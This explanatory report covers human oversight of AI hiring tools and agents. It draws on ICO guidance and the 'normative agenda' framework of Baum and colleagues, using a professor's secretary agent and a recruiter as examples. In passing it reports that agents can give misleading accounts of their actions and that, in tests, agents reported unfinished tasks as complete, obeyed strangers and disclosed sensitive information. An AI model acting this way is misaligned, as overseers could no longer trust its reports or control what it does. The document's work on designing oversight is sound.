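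A small test gives only a rough estimate of her correction rate. If she corrects 12 of 20 planted errors, her true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 36 to 81 per cent. The test can also overestimate her rate if planted errors are much more common than real ones, because people overlook rare errors more often. The employer can reduce this problem by spreading a few planted errors over many weeks.

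When a reviewer misses an error, the employer should find out why. Gaube and colleagues divide monitoring into having the right information, noticing it and interpreting it correctly. If the CV was three clicks away and the reviewer had ninety seconds, she needs a better screen and more time. If she saw the certificate but didn't know what it was, she needs training.

### Signs of rubber-stamping

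Between March 2025 and January 2026, more than 30 employers told the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, how they used automation in hiring. Most thought their software only supported decisions made by people. In *Meaningful human involvement*, a chapter of its 2026 report *Recruitment rewired*, the ICO concludes that the evidence pointed to decisions by software alone.

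In one of the ICO's case studies, a tool marks each candidate red, amber or green. The manager has been trained to review every score, but he concentrates on the green candidates and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO counts those rejections as solely automated, even though he clicked the button. A hiring round can therefore involve real human decisions about the successful candidates but not about the rejected ones.

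An employer can look for these signs that a reviewer is only approving what the system produced:

- She opens the files of high scorers but not those of low scorers.
- She spends less time on a case than it would take to read it.
- She approves planted errors as readily as correct outputs.
- Her written reasons repeat the system's score or wording.
- She needs a form or a manager's permission to disagree, but not to agree.
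- She sees cases only after the decision has taken effect.
- She can't say what would have led her to decide differently.

A low override rate, which employers often look for, proves little by itself. A perfect reviewer of a model that is 98 per cent accurate would change only two outputs in a hundred. Employers should not set a target for overrides, because staff would meet it by changing correct outputs.

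Like the EU guidelines, the ICO's draft guidance of March 2026, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (automated decision-making), requires a reviewer with the authority and competence to change the decision. The reviewer must check every decision about a person before it takes effect, so occasional spot checks are not enough. This is easy with ten shortlisted applicants but hard when an agent deals with forty an hour.

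### Why step-by-step review fails for agents

Baum and colleagues base their account on the earlier example of a professor whose agent kept declining a student's requests for supervision. Like the recruiter with forty applications an hour, the professor can't approve each action without losing the time the agent was supposed to save.

Even unlimited time to approve actions would not solve the problem, because each action can be reasonable while the series is not. Suppose an academic's agent declines one student's request for supervision because the diary is full and another's because it came at short notice. The academic might have approved each refusal. She would have to look at the whole week's refusals to see that her students can't get supervision.

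Checking the agent's plan beforehand is not enough either. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* reports that experienced programmers tend to assume an agent will follow its plan, although agents can depart from their plans and give misleading accounts of their actions.

Baum and colleagues explain the underlying difficulty by distinguishing between proximal and distal reasons. A proximal reason is closely tied to a particular action, such as a scheduling conflict. Distal reasons are broader and longer-lasting, such as plans, values and the duties of a role. A self-driving car may brake and change lanes perfectly but still fail to follow its driver's plan to arrive safely rather than quickly.

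A human secretary would learn the professor's distal reasons from working beside her and could ask about them. Baum and colleagues doubt that an agent would reliably learn them this way, so they want the professor to state them explicitly. A current model may well infer that a professor cares about her students. She still has good reason to write this down, because she can't know beforehand what the agent will infer, and her students can't hold her to a reason she never stated.

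### Writing a normative agenda

The written result is her normative agenda. Baum and colleagues divide its content into four kinds. The table illustrates them for the professor and for a recruiter whose agent handles applications.

| Content | Professor | Recruiter |
|---|---|---|
| Purposes: what the agent should achieve, and what comes first | Answer routine messages and protect time for research | Fill the post and answer every applicant within two weeks |
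| Authorisation boundaries: what it may and may not do | It may decline meetings but not share unpublished work | It may arrange interviews but not reject anyone |
| Considerations: values and duties to weigh when the rules don't settle a case | Students depend on her for supervision | A career gap says little about whether someone can plan shifts |
| Escalation triggers: when to hand a case to a person | A student would be refused twice in a month | An applicant asks for adjustments for a disability |

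The triggers connect the agenda with ordinary review. The professor doesn't approve every message, but she decides in advance which ones should reach her.

Much of the agenda follows from her job. As a supervisor she owes her students time, and as an employee she has to respect confidentiality rules. Her duties can conflict, as when a student needs urgent help on the day a funder expects a report. The agenda should address the conflicts she can foresee.

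An agenda can't list every exception to its rules. A user might tell her agent to decline unsolicited requests from the media, and then a long-standing collaborator writes to her as a journalist. Baum and colleagues therefore want agendas to include the reasons behind the rules. An agent that knows she wants to avoid interruptions by strangers has some basis for treating the collaborator differently.

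A limit on volume also belongs in an agenda. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) describes a hypothetical review agency that receives three times as many applications because AI has made them easier to produce, while better screening halves its error rate. The number of harmful approvals still rises by half (3 × ½ = 1.5). An agent that makes fewer mistakes per case can therefore do more damage in total if it handles many more cases. If the recruiter can properly review 30 proposed rejections a day, the agent should stop at 30 and leave the rest for the next day.

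### A week with the secretary agent

The professor won't get the agenda right on the first attempt. Baum and colleagues propose a cycle in which she specifies the agenda, lets the agent run, inspects what it did and revises the agenda.

Suppose her first version tells the agent to decline low-priority requests when the diary is full. On Friday she sorts the week's refusals by sender and finds that the agent turned down 9 of 12 requests from students but only 4 of 20 from collaborators and journalists. Students tend to write at short notice, after other people have taken the free hours.

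She had never written that students should come before journalists, because it seemed too obvious to mention. Inspection has revealed this unstated commitment, so she adds it to the agenda, reserves two hours a week for students and tells the agent to ask her before it refuses the same student twice. She also writes to the nine students, because the new agenda won't help anyone who needed advice this week.

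She also finds in the log that the agent sent unpublished manuscripts to six people, each of whom had a plausible reason to see one. Any one of these messages might have been acceptable, but together they put confidential work into circulation. Her institution's rules may not clearly forbid this, but she realises she wants a stricter standard, so she forbids the agent to attach unpublished work without her approval.

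Before the new agenda takes effect, she can try it on a copy of last week's messages. If the agent accepts so many meetings with students that she has no time to write the funder's report, she still has a conflict to resolve in the agenda. The following Friday, she checks whether the refusals have changed. She might review individual cases daily, patterns weekly or monthly, and the whole agenda when her job changes.

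Other people should also have a say. A student may object that two hours a week are too few, or that the agent gave no reason for its refusals. Baum and colleagues treat such objections as part of inspection, because the people affected notice things that the professor has no reason to look for.

### Four ways it can fail, and who answers

Something may still go wrong. Baum and colleagues distinguish four types of failure according to where in the cycle they arise.

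| Type of failure | What goes wrong | In the professor's case | Who answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification | The agenda is incomplete or unsuitable | It never mentions students | The professor |
| Translation | The system can't turn the agenda into a form the agent can use | It reduces "students depend on her" to a search for the word "supervision" | The provider |
| Compliance | The agent doesn't act on the agenda while running | It sends a manuscript despite the ban | The provider |
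| Inspection | Nobody compares what the agent did with the agenda | She doesn't open the log for two months | The professor, or the provider if the log is unreadable |

To identify the type of failure, the user can start with the text of the agenda. If the agenda should have covered the case but didn't, the specification failed. If it did cover the case, the fault probably lies in translation or compliance. She may be unable to tell which, because both happen inside the product, but she doesn't need to, since the provider is responsible for both. She should then ask whether a reasonable look at the log would have revealed the problem sooner. If so, inspection failed too, and she and the provider are each responsible.

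Harm can also occur when none of the four has failed. On the view that people can be answerable without fault, the professor still owes the student an explanation, though she is not to blame.

Dividing responsibility between the professor and the provider works only if she started with a suitable product. Baum and colleagues require that a system can hold reasons as well as flat rules, keeps records a person can read, and adopts changes to the agenda reliably and quickly. A buyer can test each of these in an afternoon. Someone who knows that an agent ignores its instructions and uses it anyway can't leave all the responsibility to the provider, because she should not have given it the task.

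### An illusion of control

A written agenda, a log and a record of revisions can make an organisation look in control when it is not. Baum and colleagues accept that their method could turn into "oversight theatre", but argue that its requirements at least make the pretence detectable, because an outsider can ask for the reasons behind the agenda and compare them with what the agent did.

Being able to detect a pretence offers little protection if nobody looks for it. Their definition of tracking supplies a better test. A system tracks a reason only if it would behave differently if the reason were different. The professor can therefore remove the sentence about students from a copy of the agenda and run both versions on the same messages. If the refusals are the same, the sentence had no effect on them. A recruiter can do the same with the sentence about career gaps. This test gives an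 employer the kind of evidence that Green wanted public bodies to produce before relying on human oversight.

Limits set in advance may also not count legally as human involvement. Under the ICO's draft guidance, designing a system does not count as taking part in its later decisions, because the design happens long before there is a particular person to decide about. But when software merely applies a simple rule, such as which payment cards a company accepts, the decision is the company's own. By the same reasoning, a rule that nobody without a legally required licence can get the job could count as the employer's decision, but an agent's judgement about who would make a good shift planner could not, even if the agent followed an excellent agenda. In the UK, an employer that lets an agent reject applicants based on such judgements must either provide the safeguards the law requires for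 automated decisions or have a person consider each rejection.

### Whether this asks too much of the user

Writing an agenda, reading logs and revising the text every week is a lot of work for someone who bought an agent to save time. Baum and colleagues concede that a person without support will fail at it even if the technology is sound. They want better tools and employers who treat the time this work takes as part of the job.

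The time needed to review an agent's work depends on the method. An agent that handles 40 items an hour gets through 1,600 in a 40-hour week. At 30 seconds each, the professor would need more than 13 hours to read them all. She may need an hour if she instead reads the cases the agent escalated, a table of refusals by type of sender and a random sample of 40 items. She would miss some individual mistakes but would probably notice that her students were losing out.

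A private user whose agent only books restaurants needs to do far less. A spending limit, a ban on sharing her address and a glance at the bookings may be enough. An agent needs more oversight the more it can affect other people, which is a reason to limit its powers at first and extend them as its record improves.

The objection is more serious for employees, who may have to supervise an agent under an agenda someone else wrote. Baum and colleagues note that employers and funders restrict what people can put into their agendas, and they limit their account of responsibility to one person supervising one or more agents. They leave open how it would apply when several people share the supervision or when agents negotiate with one another. If the recruiter's manager decides that the agent may reject applicants and the recruiter only reads the log, the manager wrote the specification and should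 answer for it.

Baum and colleagues conclude that an organisation should not use an agent for high-risk work until somebody can specify its limits, inspect its behaviour and correct it in practice. They thought that agents then in use did not yet meet this standard, citing tests in which agents obeyed strangers, disclosed sensitive information and reported unfinished tasks as complete. Agents are improving quickly, so an employer should test the one it means to use instead of relying on those results.
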